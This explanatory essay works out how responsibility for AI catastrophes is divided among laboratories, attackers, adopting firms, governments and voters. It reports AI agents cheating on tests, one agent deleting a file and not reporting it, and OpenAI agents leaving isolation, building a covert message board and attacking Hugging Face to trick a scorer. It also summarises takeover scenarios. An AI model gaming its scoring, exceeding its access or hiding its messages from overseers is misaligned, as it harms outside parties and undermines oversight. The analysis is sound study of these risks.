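Independence is a strong assumption, since laboratories read the same papers, hire from one another and use similar training methods. Suppose that L's and F's systems have the same hidden flaw and that F's system takes over only in cases where L's would have too. The total risk is then 8%, because F's 2 points overlap completely with L's. L bears 7 points and F bears 1, but stopping F alone would not reduce the total risk.

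When the laboratories share a flaw, the apportionment can depend as much on where the flaw came from as on whose system fails. Suppose it comes from a training method published by a third party, M, and both laboratories would have been safe without that method. The Shapley value then gives M 4.33 points, L 3.33 and F 0.33. M bears more than half because neither laboratory is dangerous without the method. If L invented the method and F copied it, L bears all 8 points.

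Most of the evidence for shared flaws comes from cheating on tests, or reward hacking, in which an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision) satisfies a task's scoring but defeats its purpose. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 frontier models a set of cybersecurity tasks, and all but one cheated. Under ordinary conditions, 37.1% of the models' passes involved cheating. Explicit instructions and threats of failure reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still cheated under the strictest prompt. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) also describes cheating as common among modern agents rather than limited to one company.

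These results show that different companies' models share a tendency to cheat, but they don't establish a shared cause. Similar training could produce the tendency, but so could tests that are easy to cheat on. The models also cheat at different rates, so a common training method is probably not the whole explanation.

### Is the leader's system the likeliest to misbehave?

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing results from a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which each model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a scenario in which an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

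| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Four models with downloadable weights scored between 16.6% and 44.1%. The seven lowest rates all came from models by OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers. Taken at face value, this suggests that a follower's system is more likely to misbehave than the leader's, which would shift responsibility for takeover risk away from the leader.

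There is some reason to take the rates seriously, since a high rate is a bad sign about how a developer trains its models. Faisal reports that Anthropic published research in August showing that models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misalignment. Cawley (2026) reports a similar argument in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*.

A low cheating rate is much less reassuring here, because takeover risk depends on how likely a system is to succeed as well as how often it tries. Grok 4.7 cheated about 64 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra. But a system that tried to escape human control 1/64 as often as another would still be more dangerous if its attempts were over 64 times as likely to work. That is quite possible when the less capable system has almost no chance against a competent security team. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier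 AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute warn that cheating could do more harm as models become more capable, even if the rate stays constant.

Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions, so a model's behavior on easy tasks doesn't show what it will do on hard ones. Thaman interprets this to mean that training appears to suppress cheating only while the model can still find an honest solution. A system trying to do something nobody has done before will often be unable to find one.

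Whether an agent cheats also depends on the agents around it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six frontier models. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A company that runs thousands of agents together can't infer their behaviour by testing them one at a time.

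The measurements are imprecise. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, wide enough to make its place among the best models uncertain. Gray Swan's tracker covers released models, but a takeover might start with a model that only its developer has used. OpenAI had the two lowest rates in the table in December, although an unreleased OpenAI model had led an attack on another company in July.

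### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The attack was far from a takeover, but it followed much of the same route, from training through internal use to a loss of control.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behaviour to training runs that began in May and June. Agents found ways to reach the internet and leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had not enabled either in many of the training environments. Elaborate cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the attack's main model, which OpenAI never intended to release. The training then reinforced the cheating, which OpenAI thinks may have made the model more inclined to use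 similar methods later.

On July 8 OpenAI started a cybersecurity evaluation with fewer safeguards than its public products have. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and many agents that received these looked for a way to cheat. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined an attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for the research group Redwood Research.

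The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. They believed that the scorer would reject a correct answer obtained improperly. They were wrong, so by OpenAI's account the attack did not improve their scores. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but they joined because they thought it would help the group.

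The damage was limited. Hugging Face said the intruders accessed five customer datasets, and OpenAI eventually regained control and locked away the main model's weights. But OpenAI was slow to notice the attack. Its security staff detected suspicious activity on July 19 and connected that activity to the attack the next day, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

This is good evidence that the early stages of the pathway can occur inside one company without a malicious user, but weaker evidence about the last stage. The agents were trying to pass a test, and although they gained extensive access to computers along the way, nothing in the investigation suggests that they aimed to seize lasting power.

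Even here, OpenAI was not the only cause. Hugging Face's software had security flaws, and some of its users had left login credentials exposed on the internet. If the attack depended on those mistakes, the people who made them get a full score on the removal test, the same as OpenAI. Most people would still blame OpenAI far more, because it created the agents, chose the conditions of the test and was the only party that could have stopped it. In this case, control and foresight concentrate responsibility more than causal contribution does.

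### One company's failure or the industry's?

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 to the public. The state is suing under its Unfair Competition Law and also claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance. It wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from them and pay $2,500 per violation.

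Bonta argues that the harm was foreseeable. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) summarises the allegations that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, deliberately left out safeguards when it experimented with them, and ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped their test environment. These allegations all concern decisions by one company. A coalition of 15 states takes a similar position in the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, which treats the attack as evidence of OpenAI's own failure.

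OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He added that OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying misaligned behaviour.

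The reply has a sound factual basis. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, and that Anthropic has reported agents escaping test environments to cheat. How much this helps OpenAI depends on what the reply means. If it means that another laboratory's agents would have attacked Hugging Face if OpenAI's had not, it is a version of "someone else would have done it". With five laboratories in that position, the removal test would assign OpenAI no share and the Shapley value would assign it a fifth. But Pusateri's statement offers no evidence for this claim.

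The reply more naturally means that every laboratory runs a similar risk of causing its own incident. In that case, OpenAI may account for only a modest part of the industry's total risk, but that does not reduce its share of this attack, which is the outcome the state is apportioning. OpenAI is in the same position as the one laboratory whose system fails when ten take the same chance.

The two accounts also concern different causes. Models across the industry may well share a tendency to cheat, but each company decides how to contain it. Thaman found that simple changes to the test environment reduced cheating by 87.7% without making the models worse at their tasks. If that holds more widely, a developer can do much to reduce cheating, even if the tendency is industry-wide.

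OpenAI's account partly supports the state on this point. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. The managers who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not understand why this mattered, and OpenAI resumed its evaluations after repairs that happened to erase the message board. The agents had built a new one by July 8. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how this happened.

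By December 6, 2026, news coverage had reported no ruling in the case. The METR and Redwood investigation can't settle it either, because it mainly covered the week from July 7 to 13 and concentrated on the agents' behaviour. In a shorter post, Greenblatt (2026) lists the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards among the questions the investigation left out.

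## Misuse by many people with many developers' models

When people misuse AI, someone intends the harm and is the obvious person to hold responsible, whereas nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face. But the attacker also needs a model, and can often choose among several. Dividing responsibility for misuse therefore means weighing the role of the person who intended the harm against that of the companies that supplied the models, even though the attacker might have been able to use another company's.

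### From the developer to the harm

A developer trains a model, builds in safeguards and decides how people can use it. Some attackers reach the model through the developer's own product, while others go through firms in between. Of these firms, the proposals in OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* cover inference providers, which host and run models, and deployers, which serve models or applications to end users. The attacker then picks a target, whose own security helps determine whether the attack succeeds.

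A developer can do more to prevent misuse if it hosts its model than if it publishes the weights. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, describes three safeguards against malicious users. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful tasks, monitor use to catch people who get past the refusals, and give access only to people it trusts. These all work best while the model runs on computers that the developer controls, where it can also close an attacker's account. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. The developer can't monitor or recall that copy, so its last chance to prevent misuse is the decision to publish.

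Responsibility for misuse is spread out because many people may carry out attacks and because each of them may have many models to choose from. These two causes affect the shares quite differently.

### One attacker and several models

Suppose an attack needs one attacker and any one of n equally useful models. The Shapley value averages each contributor's added effect over every order in which the contributors could join. If a model comes first, the attack becomes possible only when the attacker joins, so the attacker gets the credit. If the attacker comes first, the attack becomes possible when the next contributor, a model, joins, so that model's developer gets the credit.

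The attacker comes first in one out of every n + 1 orders, so the attacker's value is n/(n + 1). The developers split the remaining 1/(n + 1) equally, so each gets 1/(n(n + 1)).

| Models available | Attacker | Each developer | All developers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 5/6 | 1/30 | 1/6 |
| 10 | 10/11 | 1/110 | 1/11 |

The last column is troubling because the developers' combined share falls from 1/2 to 1/6 when five companies supply the means instead of one, even though the attack is no less likely or harmful. The attacker's share rises to 5/6, although the attacker has done nothing different. A company could exploit the rule by splitting into two subsidiaries that each released a copy of the same model, which would reduce its total share from 1/2 to 1/3.

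The attacker could have prevented the attack alone, but the developers could have prevented it only if all of them had held back. The Shapley value assigns little responsibility to parties who could have prevented an outcome only together.

### Many attackers

With more attackers, the shares depend on how the harm adds up. Suppose 100 people carry out separate, equally harmful attacks, and each can use any of five developers' models. Each attacker bears 5/6 of one attack, or about 0.8% of the total harm. Each developer bears 1/30 of every attack, or about 3.3% of the total. Each developer therefore bears four times as much of the total as any one attacker, although its share of any single attack is much smaller than the attacker's.

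The shift is much larger if the catastrophe is a single event that any of the 100 attackers could cause with any of the five models, such as the release of an engineered virus. With m attackers and n models, the developers' combined share is m/(m + n), because a model completes the attacker-model pair whenever an attacker comes first in the order. With 100 attackers and five models, the developers together bear about 95%, or 19% each, and each attacker bears about 0.05%.

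The rule assigns less to whichever side is easier to replace, so it isn't biased towards suppliers. There are probably more people willing to misuse a powerful model than companies able to build one. The calculation assumes that all 100 people try and that any of them would succeed. If only one person in the world would try, the earlier table applies.

The shares change again if the attack also depends on a mistake by the target. Suppose it requires the attacker, any one of five models, and a hospital that was late in updating its software. The attacker and the hospital then bear 10/21 each, and each developer bears 1/105. Few people would blame the hospital as much as the attacker, which is a good reason not to read a Shapley value as a measure of blame.

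### Two replies to the shrinking share

One way to keep the developers' combined share from shrinking is to treat them as a group. This method splits responsibility equally between the attacker and the industry, then divides the industry's half among the developers. With five models, each developer bears 1/10 instead of 1/30, and the combined share stays at 1/2 however many companies join. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility gives the same split. The attacker has a degree of 1 and each of the n developers has a degree of 1/n, so the developers' degrees always sum to 1, and rescaling gives them half of the total.

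Treating the developers as a single group is hard to justify, because companies that compete with one another are not acting together and other groupings are possible. For example, if the five developers are grouped by country, with three American and two Chinese, the attacker bears 2/3, each American company 1/18 and each Chinese company 1/12. A single industry group would be easier to defend if the companies had agreed on common safeguards, or if a regulator could impose the same rules on all of them.

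The other reply is to accept the small causal share and weigh fault separately, which is close to what Baron and colleagues recommend. A developer that skipped its safety tests may deserve much more than 1/30 of the blame, and one whose safeguards failed against an ingenious new trick may deserve less.

Fault also affects how many models belong in the calculation, since n should count only models that the attacker could have used. Suppose four of the five developers install safeguards that work. The fifth becomes the sole supplier, and its share rises from 1/30 to 1/2 though its own conduct hasn't changed. If one of the four later removes its safeguards, it takes on a share of 1/6. The Shapley value therefore doesn't support the excuse that a developer who joins an existing supplier bears no share of the risk, although its entry does reduce the first supplier's share.

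### Does the attacker's choice excuse the supplier?

A supplier can also argue that the attacker acted freely and deliberately, and so is solely responsible for the harm. This argument is often reasonable. People don't usually blame a shop for selling an ordinary kitchen knife that a customer later uses in a robbery, and nearly all of a large developer's users don't want to hurt anyone.

On Porter and colleagues' test of causation, the developer of the model the attacker chose still contributed to the harm, even if four substitutes were available, because the attacker and the model were enough together and neither was enough alone. Blame also requires control and foreseeable consequences, and developers often meet those conditions too. OpenAI, for example, foresees malicious users, since it plans its safeguards around them. Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier,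 Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that how far an AI system can be misused in a cyberattack or to make a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and testing.

A developer that leaves out a safeguard against malicious users can't easily excuse itself by blaming a malicious user, because the safeguard's purpose is to stop such users. The attacker's choice is a stronger excuse for a developer that took reasonable care, since no developer can yet guarantee that its safeguards will hold. Statutes have their own rules on when a later person's act relieves a supplier of liability.

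### Marginal risk

Companies can also argue for weaker safeguards on the basis of marginal risk, which is how much their own model adds to a stated baseline. Suppose a particular attack has a 2% chance of happening without AI, and a 10% chance if either or both of two equally capable models are available. Each model adds eight percentage points if the baseline is a world without AI models, but nothing if the baseline already includes the other model.

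If both developers choose the second baseline, they are applying the removal test, and neither accepts responsibility for any of the eight points. In Shapley terms, each developer counts only the orders in which it joins last. Averaging over both orders would assign each developer four points if the attacker's conduct is taken as given. If the attacker is also counted as a contributor, the attacker bears 7⅓ points of the total 10% risk and each developer bears 1⅓.

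The order of release makes the gap easier to miss. A company that released its model in January could see that it was adding eight points. After a rival released an equivalent model in June, the first company could repeat the assessment and, like the rival, get zero. Each could then keep selling its model indefinitely, arguing that withdrawing it would achieve nothing.

Marginal risk can be measured against several baselines other than competitors' models, including human performance, the models available in an earlier year and the company's own previous model. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) list these in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group in London. They accept that marginal risk is generally a sensible measure, partly because the total risk of a rare catastrophe is so hard to estimate. They object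 to using competitors as the baseline, which they consider unusual in other industries. An aviation company, for example, would be unlikely to persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

### What companies' policies allowed in 2025

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks describing how they manage severe risks from their models. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

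Anthropic and OpenAI had the clearest provisions. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, it could consider lowering its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of its danger thresholds without equivalent protection. If it lowered them, it would also have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

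OpenAI introduced its clause in April 2025. The clause allowed it to adjust its safeguards if it could rigorously confirm that a rival had released a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI also had to judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The last condition limits how far OpenAI could weaken its safeguards, but that limit would still depend on the safeguards of the least careful company.

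Meta came closest to adopting the removal test outright. Its framework counted a model as critically dangerous only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Under a literal reading, two equally dangerous models could each stay below that threshold, because removing one would still leave the other to enable the scenario. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applied the definition in practice.

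The other three were less specific. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework allowed lower security if a model was no more capable than public models with weaker security. Microsoft compared its models with existing tools, including models with downloadable weights. Amazon compared its own with public research and tools, which might include other models.

Only Anthropic and OpenAI explained their reasoning. Anthropic argued that it would add little to the risk in such a case, and OpenAI argued that a rival's careless release would limit how much its safeguards could achieve. This reasoning has some merit, because safeguards cost money and can make a product worse for honest users, and an attacker turned away by one company may go to another.

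### When a rival's model makes no difference

The argument works only if a company knows that its rival's model is as capable as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own safeguards would add little to the total risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can establish any of this reliably. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it had not determined whether the model had passed the relevant threshold. A company knows much less about a rival's model than about its own, and it has a commercial reason to conclude that the rival's safeguards are worse.

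The argument that total risk stays the same is strongest for misuse, but even then it holds only if attackers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely.

Small departures from those conditions can change the apportionment. Suppose a quarter of would-be attackers have never heard of the rival's model or can't get it to run, but all of them can use a famous company's product. The rival's model alone adds six points to the 2% baseline, and relaxing the famous model's safeguards adds two more. The Shapley values are then three points for the rival and five for the famous company, even though the rival's model was available first. If using both models together were more dangerous than using either alone, the second company would add still more risk.

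Accidents are different because they depend on how many people use a product. A model that gives bad medical advice or encourages a suicidal user harms its own users, regardless of what a competitor's model does. Williams and colleagues think structural risks might also grow with each additional deployment.

They find the argument weakest for loss of control. If one careless laboratory has a 1% risk of losing control of its model, a second laboratory with the same risk could roughly double the total, to 1.99% if the risks are independent. Escaped models might also help one another. A terrorist can use a competitor's dangerous model in place of a company's own, but the competitor's model doesn't stop the company's model from escaping. A company may therefore have a reasonable excuse for weaker safeguards against some kinds of misuse, but no comparable excuse for weaker safeguards against takeover.

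Even if every assessment were accurate, standards could still fall. One company's defection could lead several others to relax their safeguards at once. Or each company could accept an increase in risk that looks negligible by itself. If six companies each added half a percentage point, the total risk would rise by three points.

The excuse might also fail in court. Williams and colleagues compare the developers to five asbestos mines that employed the same worker, where exposure at any two was enough to cause a fatal cancer. Every mine could truthfully say that its precautions would have made no difference. The removal test assigns each mine no responsibility, while the Shapley value assigns each a fifth. Some courts would still hold every mine liable. A developer that had safeguards and then weakened them would also struggle to argue that the danger was unforeseeable.

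### The policies in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its original policy with one built around the problem of competitors. Under the original, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry-wide recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

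Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that the world's risk depends on all developers together. If a careful developer paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research or work for the public's benefit. Anthropic writes that this has not yet happened but is likely enough to prepare for.

That claim is broader than the one about interchangeable models. It implies that a careful company's absence could make the world more dangerous, as in the earlier case of a leading laboratory whose rival would have run a 10% risk. It also has the same weakness, because the company making the estimate benefits from a high estimate.

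The policy places some limits on the argument. Anthropic promises to assess the absolute risk after its safeguards, and to acknowledge when a model's absolute risk is significant, even if the model adds little to the risk from competitors' models. If the risk across the industry is high and Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its decision. If marginal risk plays a major role, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. Publishing the absolute figure would at least make the eight points in the earlier example harder to overlook.

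Anthropic also makes three commitments that depend on competitors:

- If it has a highly capable model, or is about to, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay if necessary.
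- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

None of these requires a delay when one competitor is careless, which is when the argument from marginal risk is most tempting. But Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. It also plans to maintain or improve its existing protections against known chemical and biological weapons, whatever its rivals do. Its misuse safeguards therefore depend less on competitors than one might expect from the policy's general reasoning.

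In the first two commitments, "highly capable" refers only to a threshold for AI that automates or dramatically speeds up AI research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic told investors on November 10 that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The day before, Anthropic had said that it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold. The commitment for a company in the lead covers models that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so the expectation could matter, but the commitment also requires clear evidence that no competitor is close behind.

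OpenAI's position is less settled. In May, OpenAI (2026) said that its Preparedness Framework, which contains its clause on competitors, remained the foundation of its approach. In August, after the Hugging Face attack, the company said it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems it was building, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI was still using the framework's thresholds in September, and news coverage had reported no replacement by early December.

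On November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a starting point for shared safety standards for laboratories. If companies adopted such standards and somebody enforced them, a company with weaker safeguards would have to fix them, and its rivals would not be free to weaken theirs to match.

### Who attacks, and with what

Evidence from autumn 2026 suggests that many attackers have interchangeable models. On November 24 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) says that organisations in several sectors had reported incidents involving "agentic offensive frameworks". These are programs that direct AI agents through the steps of an attack, and their makers originally designed them for authorised security testing.

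Attackers combined the frameworks with cheap open models or bought access from illegal resellers. Both routes weaken the developer's control. The developer of an open model can't cut off a particular user, while developers that can are deceived by resellers about who is using their models. The reseller is also a contributor, and is far more culpable than the developer it deceived.

The NCSC identified Artex as the framework getting the most attention, and it was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission. Responsibility could therefore concentrate around a tool even when the models are interchangeable. But if other frameworks would do the same job, Artex's makers are in much the same position as the models' developers.

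The evidence is weaker on how much risk AI has added. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses under attack were new, and that the tools gave the typical attacker no new capability. The changes were in speed, scale, persistence and cost. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, likewise predicted that AI would make hostile actors faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals. This is consistent with the risk being well above zero without AI, and with AI increasing the number of attacks more than it creates new kinds.

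AI-assisted attacks can increase without an increase in total attacks, because some criminals may be using AI for break-ins they would have carried out anyway. When the NCSC warned on November 3 of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents, experts had not yet seen the exploitation of software flaws increase to match the surge in discovered flaws (Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). To measure AI's marginal contribution, investigators would need to know how many of the autumn's attacks would have happened without it. To divide that contribution among developers, they would also need to know which models the attackers used and which others would have worked.

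### When only one model will do

Ordinary cybercriminals can use cheap models, but a catastrophic attack might need a capability that only one developer's model has. With one attacker and one such model, n is 1, and the attacker and the developer each bear half. In the earlier example, the sole developer's removal score is the full eight points, because withholding the model or making its safeguards work would remove all the risk that AI adds. If 100 people would each try to cause the same single catastrophe with that model, the developer's Shapley share rises to 100/101.

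A similar situation may arise whenever one company moves ahead. On September 1, OpenAI classified Astra as its first model with "Critical" cybersecurity capability. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The classification covers only OpenAI's models, so it doesn't rule out that a competitor had an equivalent.

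Any such lead is likely to be temporary. OpenAI describes the present as a brief "defender's window" to fix weaknesses before offensive capabilities spread. While only one company has a capable model, its safeguards alone can prevent an attack. Once a second company releases an equally capable model without effective safeguards, each developer's removal score can fall to zero, and both must act to prevent an attack.

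## Structural risk, where no single act is decisive

In a structural catastrophe, almost no single contributor could prevent the harm by holding back, and many contributors never build a model or attack anyone. Ordinary business decisions could be enough to cause the catastrophe.

### The Production Web

Critch and Russell illustrate this in *TASRA* with a story called the Production Web. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and competing software companies turn it into assistants that recommend profitable decisions to managers. The managers find they can automate nearly all their own work. Within a few years, software and robots can do almost any job faster and more cheaply than people. Living standards rise in most countries, and most people who lose their jobs get generous severance pay. Companies that keep human staff can't match their rivals'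 prices, so nearly all either automate fully or close.

Automated companies in materials, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing then start trading mainly with one another, because they are the quickest partners. Eventually they can meet all their needs among themselves. Their goals are a rough mixture of profit, size, market share and status, which their software learned by imitating human executives. Auditors can't follow what the companies are doing, and even the boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or only appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, people depend too much on the companies' facilities to shut them down, and the companies go on using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

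Nobody in the story intends any harm, and each decision to automate makes sense given what other companies are doing. A manager who refused would only have lost business to a competitor. Critch and Russell trace the outcome partly to competition, which pushed companies to hand over control, and partly to people's failure to agree on when to slow down or stop, which is hard to attribute to anyone in particular.

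The story also doesn't fully explain why people couldn't fix the problem through their votes or spending. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. People influence economies, cultures and states partly through explicit controls, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without them. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI does the work instead, both kinds of influence weaken.

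These losses reinforce one another. When companies replace workers with AI, wages buy a smaller share of what the economy produces, so ordinary customers have less influence over what it makes. A government that gets its revenue from automated companies has less reason to please its citizens. AI-generated content changes the culture in which citizens decide what to demand. Meanwhile, companies automate to keep up with competitors, investors favour companies that automate, states fear falling behind, and individuals use AI because it helps them.

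Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds this account and Kasirzadeh's accumulation scenario implausible as they stand. Both include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that holds it back, so in both, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In earlier periods of technological change, people formed movements, fought over the new technology and sometimes changed its course. Jedlička uses these precedents only as rough guides and doesn't argue that resistance to AI would succeed. But if it could succeed, "nobody could have stopped it" would be a weaker excuse, and governments and voters who didn't try would share the responsibility.

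### Harms that make one another worse

A structural catastrophe could also grow out of very different harms. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, argues that cyberattacks, disinformation, accidents, unemployment and concentrated wealth could together do much more damage than the sum of their separate effects, mainly because some of them weaken society's ability to deal with the others.

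Inequality can turn people against their government and make it less able to act. A long emergency uses up money and staff, as Covid did when it left British hospitals with little spare capacity. Rich people can buy protection from many of the harms, so they have less reason to fix them. Disinformation makes it harder for everyone else to agree on what is wrong.

Bales describes three ways this could end. A few people or states might gain lasting control, or AI systems might come to make most important decisions without anyone planning it. Third, AI systems might take over, which would be easier in a society that had already given them a great deal of power and lost much of its capacity to resist. One laboratory's system might then succeed only because many other people had weakened the defences against it.

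Bales wants to show that such a polycrisis is plausible enough to study, so the paper deliberately sets aside interactions that would reduce the harm. For example, a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents worse accidents.

Damage is hard to apportion when harms interact, even if there are only two. Suppose disinformation alone would do 10 units of damage and mass unemployment alone would do 20, but together they do 50. The removal test assigns 30 units to disinformation and 40 to unemployment, which adds up to 70 although the total damage is only 50. Bales warns against this double counting. The Shapley value avoids it by splitting the extra 20 units equally, which assigns 20 to disinformation and 30 to unemployment. A company that spread the disinformation would then be responsible for twice the damage it would have done without the unemployment. Whether it deserves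 blame for all of that damage depends on what it could have foreseen.

### Who counts as a contributor?

All these accounts involve far more contributors than a takeover by one laboratory's system:

- Developers build the systems and decide who can use them.
- Adopting firms put the systems to work in place of people.
- Investors fund both, and often reward rapid automation.
- Governments decide what to regulate and whether to encourage a race.
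- Voters choose the governments.

The apportionment can reasonably include people who never touch the technology. Jess Whittlestone and a co-author point out in the forum post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* that incentives can lead even competent, well-intentioned actors to do harmful things. Somebody usually creates or maintains those incentives. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of inventors opening a door and other people deciding whether to walk through it. In modern times, the people who want to use a technology often pay someone to invent it. Chin also places much of the management of gradual loss of control after development, in how society integrates AI and whether people can still meet their basic needs.

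But each class added to the list reduces the developers' share. Suppose there are five developers and the catastrophe requires the conduct of every class on the list. If each class counts as one contributor, and the developers divide their class's share equally, the Shapley values are as follows.

| Contributors counted | Share of each class | Share of each developer |
|---|---|---|
| Developers only | 100% | 20% |
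| Developers and adopting firms | 50% | 10% |
| The above and investors | 33.3% | 6.7% |
| The above and governments | 25% | 5% |
| The above and voters | 20% | 4% |

In every row, the developers do the same things, and all five together could have prevented the catastrophe by holding back. A developer that wants a small share therefore has a reason to count as many kinds of contributor as possible, while anyone suing a developer has a reason to count few.

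The Shapley value gives some protection against adding irrelevant people to the list of contributors, because anyone whose conduct makes no difference to any group gets a share of zero. But it doesn't settle whether voters belong on the list. Together they might be able to change a government's policy, but treating them as a single contributor assumes that millions of people can act as one, and the candidates may all offer the same policy.

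Counting more contributors can also increase the risk a developer bears. In the earlier example, where laboratory F would have replaced laboratory L, L bears 2 percentage points of risk if F's conduct is treated as part of the background, but 5 if F is also counted as a contributor. Anyone proposing a set of contributors should therefore explain why they treat everyone else as part of the background.

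### A hundred fishermen

*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) uses a simpler example to show how a large group can cause a disaster that no single member could have prevented. A hundred fishermen live by a lake, and all the fish will die out if at least ten of them overfish this year. Each fisherman expects at least ten others to overfish, so he expects restraint to cost him money without saving the fish. All hundred overfish, and the fish die out.

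The removal test gives each fisherman 0, because the other 99 would have destroyed the stock without him. His overfishing would be decisive only if exactly nine others overfished, so 90 would have to stop, and his degree of responsibility is therefore 1/91. The Shapley value gives him 1/100, because whoever joins tenth destroys the stock, and each of the 100 is equally likely to be tenth.

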